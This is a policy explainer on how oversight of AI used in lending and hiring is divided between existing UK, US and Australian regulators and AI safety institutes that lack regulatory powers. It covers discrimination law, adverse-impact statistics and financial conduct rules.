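# AI in lending and hiring: how oversight is divided between existing regulators and AI safety institutes that are not regulators

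## The two kinds of body and what each is responsible for

Banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. In the UK, the US and Australia, the public bodies that already policed lending, hiring and the handling of personal data oversee these decisions, rather than a dedicated national AI regulator. The UK and US governments have also each created a separate technical institute to study the most advanced AI models, and Australia's has announced one. The institutes look for dangers such as a model's ability to help with a cyber-attack or a chemical weapon, and they have no legal power over the companies whose models they test.

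An existing regulator is a public body whose legal powers predate current AI. Some are sector regulators, which oversee one industry. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, oversees financial firms. Other regulators cover a single subject, such as data protection or equality, across the economy. A safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced models but cannot make rules, compel access or impose penalties.

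This division is harder to follow because the two kinds of body often deal with the same technology. For example, the software that sorts loan applications may run on a model that a safety institute tests.

### One model, two decisions

Suppose a bank buys a product that sorts loan applications into those to approve, decline, or refer to staff. An employer buys a product from a different company that ranks CVs. Both sellers built their products around the same frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, rather than a model they trained themselves. They send it their text and use its output.

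The company that trained the model is its developer. The two software companies are vendors. The bank and the employer are deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system to make or support decisions. The loan applicant deals only with the bank and will probably never learn the names of the vendor or the developer.

In the loan case, the developer, the vendor and the bank all affect whether an applicant is refused. The developer selects the training data and shapes the model's general behaviour, probably without considering lending. The vendor writes the instructions sent to the model with every application, chooses which facts to include (income, debts, perhaps the applicant's explanation of a missed payment) and turns the model's reply into a score. The bank sets the score below which it declines applicants and decides whether staff may overrule that result. If the bank raises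 its cut-off, it will refuse some applicants it would previously have accepted, even though the model has not changed.

A government can regulate an AI model or the decisions made with it. Regulation at the point of use means applying the law to what an AI system does in a particular decision, whichever model it uses. For example, an official might ask whether a bank treated an applicant lawfully. Regulating the model would mean setting requirements for the developer to meet before anyone builds on it.

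The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran UK AI policy until 2026, distinguished the companies' roles less clearly. In the glossary to its *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), developers include anyone who adapts or combines models and applications, and deployers include anyone who supplies or uses an application. Our two vendors would each count as both a developer and a deployer. This describes what vendors do reasonably well, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of the three companies should have checked the product for bias.

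Bias has two main legal forms. Disparate treatment, which UK law calls direct discrimination, means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. An example would be if the CV product ranked the same CV lower when the name at the top was a woman's.

Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination in UK law, arises when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, the CV product might mark down every candidate with a two-year gap in employment, which would affect more women than men because more women take time out to raise children. The employer would need a good reason for penalising the gap, even though the software had no data on candidates' sex.

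Both definitions are about what happens to people. The second depends on who applied, where the employer set the cutoff, and whether the job really requires unbroken experience, and no one can find those facts inside the model. A laboratory test could show that a model tends to penalise career gaps, but not that this employer broke the law.

### What a regulator can do and an institute cannot

Five powers matter most here: making binding rules, inspecting firms, compelling them to hand over information, fining them, and ordering them to compensate the people they harmed. The FCA has all five over the financial firms it authorises. Other existing regulators have fewer. The UK's data protection regulator can demand information, audit an organisation and fine it heavily, but people who want compensation generally have to go to court. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces British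 discrimination law, can investigate an employer but cannot fine one, and a rejected candidate who wants damages has to take the employer to an employment tribunal. By this measure, the bank in the example faces a much more powerful regulator than the employer does.

The UK's institute has none of the five. Its founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), describes it as "not a regulator" and says it would not certify any system as safe or hold responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its channels for sharing information with companies were also to be voluntary. The institute can test models, carry out research, publish its results and advise. Testing is the closest it comes to inspection, but it depends on developers' cooperation for early access. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, leading developers promised to share their most powerful models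 with governments for testing, but the promise was not legally binding.

If the institute found that the shared model rated loan applicants lower when they had foreign-sounding names, it could tell the developer, warn the FCA and publish the finding. It could not order the bank to stop using the product or to reopen applications. The FCA could take action to make the bank do both. But the FCA does not usually authorise the developer, so its powers over the model are much weaker, even though it has the strongest powers over the lending decision.

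### The UK: from safety to security

The British policy of relying on existing regulators is older than the institute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the policy to 2018. The government kept to it in its 2021 National AI Strategy, but acknowledged that regulators in different sectors might contradict one another and that their responsibilities might overlap, burdening firms twice. A March 2023 white paper then set out five principles for regulators to apply, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision.

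In its February 2024 response to the consultation on that white paper, DSIT confirmed that regulators would interpret the five principles within their existing remits. A new central government team would look for gaps between those remits, and £10 million would help build the regulators' expertise. DSIT asked a number of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. It also conceded that highly capable general-purpose models posed a particular challenge to a system that regulates AI according to the context in which it is used, and it made a case for future binding requirements on the few companies that develop them. A new government took office that year and promised to act on this, but it had not done so by July 2025, when Ritchie and colleagues published their history. The EU, by contrast, had chosen to regulate both the development and the use of frontier models.

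The other half of the British response was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the successor to a Frontier AI Taskforce set up earlier that year. The government called it the first state-backed organisation of its kind. DSIT's founding paper for the institute listed four areas for early testing. One of them, societal impacts, included "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". The paper also listed techniques for finding bias in training data as a possible research project.

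Fifteen months later the government had dropped this part of the plan. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. DSIT's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". It concentrated on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

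Kyle said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, which is hard to reconcile with the founding paper. Security may well have dominated the institute's work in practice from the start, but the government put discrimination on its list in 2023 and took it off in 2025.

Kyle pointed to two other efforts to deal with bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports technical and social remedies for discrimination by AI, and his department's work on AI assurance covers methods for checking that systems are trustworthy. Neither is a regulator, and he did not mention the regulators.

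The clearest statement of the division came that autumn, in reply to a written question in the House of Lords about whether ministers planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government on 28 October without a direct yes or no. She described the institute as a body for scientific research into the most serious emerging risks, and said: "Most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by existing regulators." She noted that data protection, competition and equality law already applied, along with the rules of particular sectors. By that answer, existing regulators are responsible for both the loan product and the CV product. She didn't say which systems are exceptions, though the frontier model underneath the two products is an obvious candidate.

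AISI has since changed departments. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and scrapped DSIT within his first week (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). The official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office), transfers the institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. In October, the description attached to the AI Security Institute website still gave DSIT as its parent department. *AI to power change at the heart of government* (Cabinet Office, 2026) names Lord Vallance as chair of a new AI Taskforce, which serves the prime minister directly.

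The same reshuffle moved the Office for Equality and Opportunity from the Cabinet Office to the housing and local government ministry. The change is minor, but it means the government's equality policy team left the centre of government just as its AI testers arrived.

The fact sheet gives AISI a new home but no new powers. Ministers have not ruled out wider change. In a letter to a Commons committee chair on 23 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was still examining how existing institutions and the regulatory framework needed to respond, and was considering the full range of interventions. In a speech at Imperial College London the following month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." But when Burnham addressed the dangers of advanced AI before a parliamentary committee,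 he relied on persuasion. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation of their models, which they can decline.

### The US: three names

The Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute, also in November 2023, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and kept the body within NIST. At an awards ceremony a few days earlier, he had said that people want somewhere to go to find out whether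 a model is safe, "and we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The institute got its third name in autumn 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably as a result. The order's text, reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one. In American official documents, the term therefore includes even a simple CV-ranking program, although "superintelligence"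 elsewhere means AI that far surpasses human beings.

The institute's job barely changed when it was last renamed. The task list on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list almost word for word apart from the new initials, and does not mention lending, hiring or discrimination. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, and evaluates models for demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

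The list doesn't assign those subjects to any other body either. The American division of responsibility follows mostly from older federal statutes, rather than from ministerial statements as in Britain. These statutes give consumer lending to agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and job discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Neither agency depends on CAISI for its authority, and CAISI has none over banks or employers.

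### Australia: an adviser to the regulators

Australia came to the arrangement later and wrote it down more fully. In the safety chapter of its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* provides that agencies and regulators "will retain responsibility" for AI-related harms within their own domains. The same chapter announces an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI and to share what it learns. (Its initials are also AISI, unfortunately.)

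The plan distinguishes upstream risks, which come from a model's capabilities and the way developers build and train it, from downstream harms, which people suffer when someone uses the system. In the running example, a tendency in the frontier model to favour certain names is an upstream risk, and a refused loan is a downstream harm. The Australian Government wants its institute to work on both. For downstream harms, the institute is to help existing regulators ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law, including legal standards of fairness, and the regulators are to tell the institute about any gaps they find in the law. The regulator, not the institute, would still take action over the loan. But the Australian institute's remit includes fairness, as its British counterpart's did in 2023 but no longer does.

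## Why governments divide the work this way

The division rests on several separate arguments, and a reader can accept one and reject the others. For example, the argument for leaving lending and hiring to existing regulators does not explain why the institutes have no powers.

### Judging a decision in its context

The case for relying on existing regulators has two premises. First, whether a lending or hiring decision is lawful depends on its circumstances, such as who applied and what the job requires. Second, regulators already have the statutes, case data and remedies to deal with unlawful decisions. If both are true, regulators should police decisions that involve AI as they police any others.

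The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made this case to MPs and peers in February 2026. He said that existing law imposes the same responsibilities whether a company uses AI or linear regression, a much older statistical technique (transcript, Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that the think tank drew up with people from industry, academia and civil society, also favours keeping the British approach. It argues that regulators who know a sector are best placed to understand how AI affects it.

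To test the first premise, suppose two employers buy the same CV-ranking product. The same 100 men and 100 women apply to both, and the model gives each applicant the same score at both employers. Employer A has many vacancies and sets a low cut-off, while Employer B wants a short list and sets a high one.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Women who pass | 54 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
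| Women's pass rate divided by men's | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gap between the pass rates | 6 points | 8 points |
| Women's rejection rate divided by men's | 1.15 | 1.10 |

Forty men and 42 women score between the two cut-offs, so B turns away almost equal numbers of the men and women A accepted. That leaves 20 men but only 12 women. When few people pass, a modest difference in scores can produce a large difference in the ratio.

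The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), sets out a rule of thumb for such ratios in guidelines that date from 1978. Federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity that the employer has to justify. B's ratio of 0.60 falls below this four-fifths threshold, but A's ratio of 0.90 does not.

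The alarm can be false. The guidelines allow that a large gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The usual check is a z-test:

$$z = \frac{p_m - p_w}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_m}+\frac{1}{n_w}\right)}}$$

Here $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the pass rates for men and women, $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the pass rate for everyone together. For employer B, $p$ is 0.16 and $z$ is about 1.54, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. If men and women were equally likely to pass, a gap at least this big would turn up about one time in eight. With about 160 applicants of each sex and the same pass rates, $z$ would exceed the threshold.

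Passing the rule of thumb also proves little, because under the guidelines a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Employer A's six-point gap would become statistically significant with a little over 500 applicants of each sex, and a big employer gets that many in a week.

Even a real disparity may be lawful. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) describes the test in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination. The claimant first identifies a practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Employer B might have good evidence that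 only people with very high scores do the job well, while employer A might have no evidence that the score predicts anything. With enough applicants, employer A could lose and employer B could win, even though A has the better ratio.

If B's interviewers then choose men and women so that the hiring process as a whole has no adverse impact, the guidelines say federal agencies will not usually take action over the CV stage alone.

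A laboratory that tested only the model would know none of this, so the first premise holds. AI researchers have sometimes overlooked this. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises work on algorithmic fairness for treating the four-fifths ratio as if it were the legal test.

The EEOC may soon withdraw this rule. On 16 October 2026 it sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, which probably include this one, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The agency planned for the change to take effect in January 2027. Title VII would still forbid unjustified disparate impact, since an agency can't repeal a statute.

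### A real vendor with 156 employers

Something like the two-employer example has happened on a large scale. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played a set of online games.

Across all positions, the product recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported similar results. But American guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions they could assess. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

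The cause differed from the one in the invented example. The researchers applied the same cut-off to every position, but pymetrics trained its models for particular clients, using at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role as examples of success. The records lacked the race of about 60% of applicants, and employers could choose whether pymetrics collected it. The extent of the problem is therefore uncertain, though the researchers think they underestimated it. Still, an auditor who looked only at the vendor's overall figures would have passed the product. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position separately, which requires data from each employer.

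That is a problem for the second premise, because regulators have the statutes and at least some of the remedies, but it is much less clear that they have the data. The EEOC has also proposed ending its requirement that employers keep records for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity, although that proposal is at an earlier stage. Regulation at the point of use depends on noticing what happens after release, and *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) cites a finding by the US standards agency NIST that monitoring of AI systems after release remains underdeveloped compared with testing beforehand.

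In a paper supporting the sector approach, the Tony Blair Institute concedes that many British regulators lack the money, powers and expertise to deal with algorithmic discrimination. It adds that some uses of AI, such as educational technology, have no regulator at all. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Narayan whether the government had finished analysing the gaps, he said he had not seen "a single look" at where they were. He could not say whether regulators outside his department's remit had reviewed their own gaps.

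### One laboratory for every sector

The case for a central institute starts with a shortage of people who know how to test a frontier model properly. Some of the tests also require classified knowledge, and the results matter to every sector that uses the model. A government would therefore do better to put its testers in one place than to have a dozen regulators compete for them.

DSIT cited the need for secrecy when it founded the British institute, arguing that only governments could run tests on matters of national security. In the US, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has emphasised how the American institute helps other agencies. In January 2026, while preparing a bill to make the institute permanent, he called its evaluations essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk.

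The most relevant academic work, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), compares how nine regimes, mostly American, divide audits between public and private bodies in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. In aviation, public bodies help design the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body oversees the auditors.

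Stein and colleagues found that governments tend to do more of the work themselves when the potential harm to outsiders is high, the risk is uncertain, companies' claims are expensive to check, and the information is sensitive. Governments also do more when there are few companies to audit. Frontier AI has few developers, and some tests of it could reveal ways to build weapons. They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most critical tests, especially those that look inside the model. Private firms could do the more routine tests under public supervision.

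This supports something like a safety institute, but the study describes who carries out audits in each industry and did not measure how effective the audits were. It also excluded audits of products, so its recommendations do not cover the loan product or the CV product.

That reasoning can be extended to hiring, though. There are too many CV-screening products for any public laboratory to test, so private auditors would have to do most of that work. A secretive government body would also be a poor fit for a basic bias test of the frontier model, because the test requires no classified information or access to the model's inner workings. The tester could send the model pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name and compare the results.

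Even for weapons, the case for secrecy is weaker than it looks. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) list criteria for assigning this work, including expertise, security clearance, urgency and conflicts of interest. They warn against overestimating the need for clearances. For example, someone without a clearance can develop a test of how well a model helps troubleshoot laboratory work in biology.

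The shortage of experts is not necessarily a reason to give the work to a government institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that most governments struggle to recruit and keep experts, and it proposes that private auditors do most of the work under public oversight. It adds that this would avoid concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution. Regulators can also recruit experts. Narayan told the committee that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had significantly increased its hiring of machine-learning engineers.

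The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies AI and society, disputes the idea that one test can serve every sector. Its critique of the British institute, *Safety first?* (2024), argues that tests of a general-purpose model reveal very little about the safety of a product built on it. Small changes to the product can alter its behaviour unpredictably or override the developer's safeguards, and the version people use may differ from the one the British institute tested.

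Testing the model is still useful for finding faults that survive the vendor's changes. If the CV vendor removes names before sending applications to the model, a bias against certain names can't affect the employer's decisions by that route, but a tendency to mark down career gaps probably would still affect them. The institute could warn every sector about both faults, but someone would have to check each product to see which it had.

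### Why the testers cannot punish anyone

The first institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, began without regulatory powers, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in its summary of a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The main argument for this is that developers, who hold most of the information about their models, will share more of it with a body that can't use it to punish them.

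The Tony Blair Institute's paper recommends that Parliament give Britain's AI safety institute a basis in law and independence from ministers, but warns that turning it into a regulator would undermine its trusted position. Its model is the National Data Guardian, an official who issues guidance on health and care data while a separate regulator enforces the law. DSIT's founding paper similarly suggested that the institute could act as a trusted intermediary between AI companies, because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can tell each other.

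Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute's access to models before release was unparalleled anywhere in the world, and that he had seen no reason to think changing its legal design would improve that access. How well voluntary access has worked in practice is disputed.

Another argument for dividing the work is that it improves the evidence. A tester who is not trying to win a case can publish results that are awkward for everyone, including the government. The regulator can then decide separately whether the evidence justifies action.

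But the two arguments conflict. In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute also recommends that the safety institute share relevant information with sector regulators, partly to help them hold developers to account. A developer worried about a fine probably won't care much whether the safety institute imposes it or passes on the evidence. Developers therefore take a greater risk by confiding in the safety institute as it becomes more useful to the FCA. Governments can reduce this conflict with rules about what the safety institute may pass on, but they can't remove it.

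Testing can also be compulsory when the testers have no power to punish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes different bodies to set standards, carry out evaluations and settle disputes. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, a committee would choose the evaluator for each case, and no company could suppress the findings. The evaluators could not fine companies, but they would not depend on their goodwill either.

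*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that under voluntary arrangements, developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares AI with medicines, whose makers must meet a regulator's standards of evidence before selling them. It wants laws to compel access and allow officials to block unsafe releases, which would make AI safety institutes much more like regulators. Companies may trust an institute less if it can block their releases or fine them. That is a reasonable objection to giving it those powers, but a weaker objection to a legal right of access, since a company that must give access has less need to trust the institute.

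### Finding the fault once

The two-employer example shows that regulators are needed, but the institute also has reason to test for discrimination. If the frontier model ranks a CV lower when it has a woman's name at the top, every vendor that sends names to the model may pass on the same fault. One laboratory could find the fault once. Otherwise, thousands of employers would have to look for it separately, and if 5,000 of them spent £2,000 each, the total would be £10 million.

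*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the premise behind this objection: risks that evaluators find in a general-purpose model may affect companies elsewhere in the supply chain, and there is little infrastructure for informing those companies. Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan that several witnesses to the Joint Committee on Human Rights had also argued for dealing with risks during design and development. He replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release, while the institute examines models before it. That is a good answer for cyber-attacks, but it leaves discrimination without oversight before release, because the government took bias out of the institute's focus in 2025.

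Besides the cost, most employers have too few applicants to find the fault. Employer B had 200 applicants and a ratio of 0.60, which could still have been due to chance. A firm with 20 applicants of each sex is very unlikely to detect a problem. A laboratory can send the model 100,000 CVs and change only the names. A regulator could instead combine data from many small employers, but the pymetrics figures show that combined data can easily hide a problem in particular jobs.

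Laboratory results could also help to settle legal cases, though not on their own. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) considers a vendor that can cheaply reduce a model's disparate impact without much loss of accuracy. The improved model might then count as a less discriminatory alternative, which would make an employer liable for failing to use it. A public laboratory might be able to compare the two models, which a rejected candidate can't do.

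Defenders of the division have three replies. The first is that the institute needs a limited remit because its staff are scarce, discrimination already has regulators, and hardly anyone else in government can test whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon. This is a good reason to put weapons first, but a less convincing reason to do no work on bias, since a simple automated test takes far less expert time than an attempt to break a model's safeguards. Stein and colleagues describe standard benchmarks as quicker and more settled than adversarial tests.

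The reply also assumes that existing regulators can do the work. According to the Tony Blair Institute in 2024, the government had allocated £400 million to the AI safety institute up to the end of the decade, compared with the £10 million for existing regulators. The regulators are responsible for addressing discrimination, but the safety institute has most of the money and the early access to models.

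Another argument for the division is that it keeps the institutes politically neutral. When Peter Kyle renamed the British institute, he distanced it from arguments over what counts as bias, and events in the US show why a minister might want to do that. On 28 October 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to withdraw its guidance on screening job applicants for criminal records, which had rested largely on concerns about disparate impact. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) reports that the vote split along party lines. An institute that published figures on group disparities could lose the next government's support and then be unable to test for anything else.

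This is probably the best of the replies if the aim is for the institute to survive. It is less persuasive as a claim to neutrality, because deciding not to measure discrimination also pleases one side more than the other. The institute could publish the measurements and leave it to regulators and courts to decide what they mean.

The last reply is that nobody agrees on what to measure. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) lists several competing measures and cites research on their incompatibility. Of the two employers, for example, B looks worse on the ratio of pass rates but better on the ratio of rejection rates, although both ratios come from the same people and the same scores.

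Another common measure, equal opportunity, compares only the people who would do the job well. Suppose 25 of the men and 15 of the women who applied to B are suitable, and everyone who passed is suitable. The product then passed 20 of the 25 suitable men and 12 of the 15 suitable women, which is 80% of each group. B's process is fair by this measure, even though its ratio of pass rates is 0.60. To equalise the pass rates, B would have to pass at least five unsuitable women or reject more of the suitable men.

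So the institute could not certify a model as fair without choosing between competing measures of fairness. But DSIT never intended it to certify models as safe either, and it still tests them. Some tests for bias also don't require choosing a measure. If a candidate's rank falls when the tester changes only the name on the CV, something has gone wrong under any definition of fairness.

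## How financial regulators oversee AI in lending

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan at the bank in the running example. She missed a credit-card payment last year, and before that she spent two years out of work raising a child. The vendor's product scores her at 40. The bank's cut-off is 60, so the product rejects her application without anyone at the bank reading it.

In both the UK and the US, several laws apply to this refusal, and different bodies enforce them.

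| Step | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to lend | Prudential Regulation Authority and FCA | Federal or state bank supervisors |
| Checks on the bank's models | Prudential Regulation Authority and FCA | Federal bank supervisors |
| Discrimination | Courts, Equality and Human Rights Commission | Courts, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, bank supervisors, Justice Department, states |
| What the bank must tell her | Data protection regulator, FCA | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, bank supervisors |
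| Remedy | Financial Ombudsman Service or a court | A court, or a settlement won by a public body |

### The British rules

To lend to the public, a bank needs permission from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that checks whether banks are financially sound. The PRA grants it with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which then polices how the bank treats its customers. The permission covers lending with any technology. The AI's vendor and developer don't lend money, so the FCA's lending rules apply to the bank.

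The broadest of these rules is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under the Duty, the FCA can ask how the bank knows that its refusals are sensible, and whether some groups of customers fare worse than others. The Duty doesn't entitle anyone to a loan, and if the applicant couldn't afford the repayments, a refusal was probably the good outcome. She can't sue the bank for breaching the Duty, so she depends on the FCA to enforce it.

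Under the Senior Managers Regime, the FCA can also hold a named executive responsible. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas assigned to them, so the head of lending can't just blame the vendor. However, the head of lending may not fully understand the product. In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of financial firms, 75% were already using AI, and 46% had only a partial understanding of the AI they used. Outside suppliers provided about a third of the applications.

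The applicant's two years out of work raise the same question of indirect discrimination as the CV product did. Under the Equality Act 2010, the bank would have to justify a penalty for career gaps as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, and the bank might well win, but only with good evidence that an old career gap predicts missed repayments even among people with the same income today.

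The FCA doesn't enforce the Equality Act, although conduct that breaches the Act could also breach the Consumer Duty, which the FCA does enforce. An applicant who believes a bank discriminated against her would have to go to court herself or persuade the Equality and Human Rights Commission to investigate, and she would have no figures on how the bank treated other applicants.

Data-protection law applies because no person took part in the decision. UK law used to ban fully automated decisions with significant effects unless they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept tight limits on using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, but otherwise replaced the ban with safeguards. The bank must tell the applicant about the decision and let her challenge it, and a person must reconsider it if she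 asks. GLACIS, a compliance vendor, gives 5 February 2026 as the start date for the new rules and 19 June for a separate right to complain.

The change is smaller for lenders than for many other organisations, because lenders could often already rely on the contract exception. The safeguards also don't apply when the loan product refers an application to staff and someone gives it proper consideration, because the decision is then no longer fully automated.

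In Britain, an applicant can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision, but lenders, unlike those in America, have no general duty to list specific reasons for a refusal. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit reference agency's file must say so and name the agency. Lenders want more guidance, and in *Look before you leap* their trade association, the CCTA, asks for a model notice that covers the decision's logic, the sources of data and the right to human review.

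A good notice would also help people spot mistakes. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an online experiment that tested, among other things, how well different explanations of algorithm-assisted credit decisions helped people judge whether a decision was wrong.

If the bank rejects her complaint, the applicant can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free, can order compensation, and is much easier to use than the courts. But the ombudsman mostly considers one complaint at a time, and a small bias spread over 50,000 applications may not make any single decision look unreasonable.

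### The Mills Review and the FCA's examples

The FCA has not written special rules for AI. In late 2025 it told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that it would remain technology-neutral and rely on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. It also asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives, to examine how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond.

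*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concluded in July that the regulatory framework "remains fit for purpose". It drew on 140 written submissions and reported that no firm wanted to change how senior managers are held accountable. That is fairly weak evidence that the system works for borrowers, because firms that already comply with flexible rules have good reason to prefer them to new ones.

Mills sorted uses of AI by how much the human still does, from operating the AI as a tool to monitoring the results while it acts within set limits. He found that the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work well when AI recommends and a person decides. But when people only monitor the results, he expects firms to struggle to show that anyone has meaningful control or that customers get good outcomes.

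Mills treats this mostly as a problem for the years up to 2030, but the loan product arguably has it already. It declines the applicant under a limit set by the bank, and staff may see only the monthly totals. Lenders have used automatic scorecards this way for decades, but anyone at the bank can look up how many points a scorecard deducts for a missed payment, which nobody can do with a frontier model. Only 2% of AI uses in the Bank of England and FCA survey were classed as fully autonomous, so Mills may be right about most of the market. Still, an automatic refusal is one of the cases where a borrower most needs someone to be accountable.

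Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA's board and executives:

- Review whether the limits of financial regulation still make sense when people use general-purpose AI for money decisions.
- Coordinate more closely with other authorities in the UK and abroad.
- Track how far firms hand decisions to AI, and clarify how the existing rules apply.
- Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess models and systems.
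- Lay the foundations for AI agents that manage people's finances.
- Give FCA supervisors AI tools that can find patterns across many firms.
- Develop a public-interest AI service to help people understand and manage their money.

The AI Lab proposal would change the division of work between regulators and safety institutes. Mills wants the FCA to be able to evaluate models without "relying solely on firms' or providers' own assessments". The FCA would then have some testing capacity of its own and could test models on lending, which AISI has little reason to do. Mills also advised the FCA to maintain appropriate relationships with AISI, mainly with fraud, financial crime and cyber-attacks in mind, though he allowed for other subjects.

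The financial regulators already have one possible route to the developer, the Critical Third Parties regime. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the regulators then oversee the services it provides to the sector. This is useful if a model outage stops 20 banks from lending, but much less useful if a working model penalises applicants for career gaps. Mills notes that the FCA's powers under the regime are restricted to systemic issues, and recommends that it consider asking the government to strengthen them.

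On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It creates no new expectations, according to a legal summary published by Mondaq (2026). The FCA says boards should set the firm's appetite for AI risk. It considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their areas from the design stage onwards, and they need to understand it well enough to challenge it, though not in full technical detail. The FCA also warns firms against depending too much on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. If a bank's staff keep having to correct an AI-based loan product, for example, the bank should consider changing the product.

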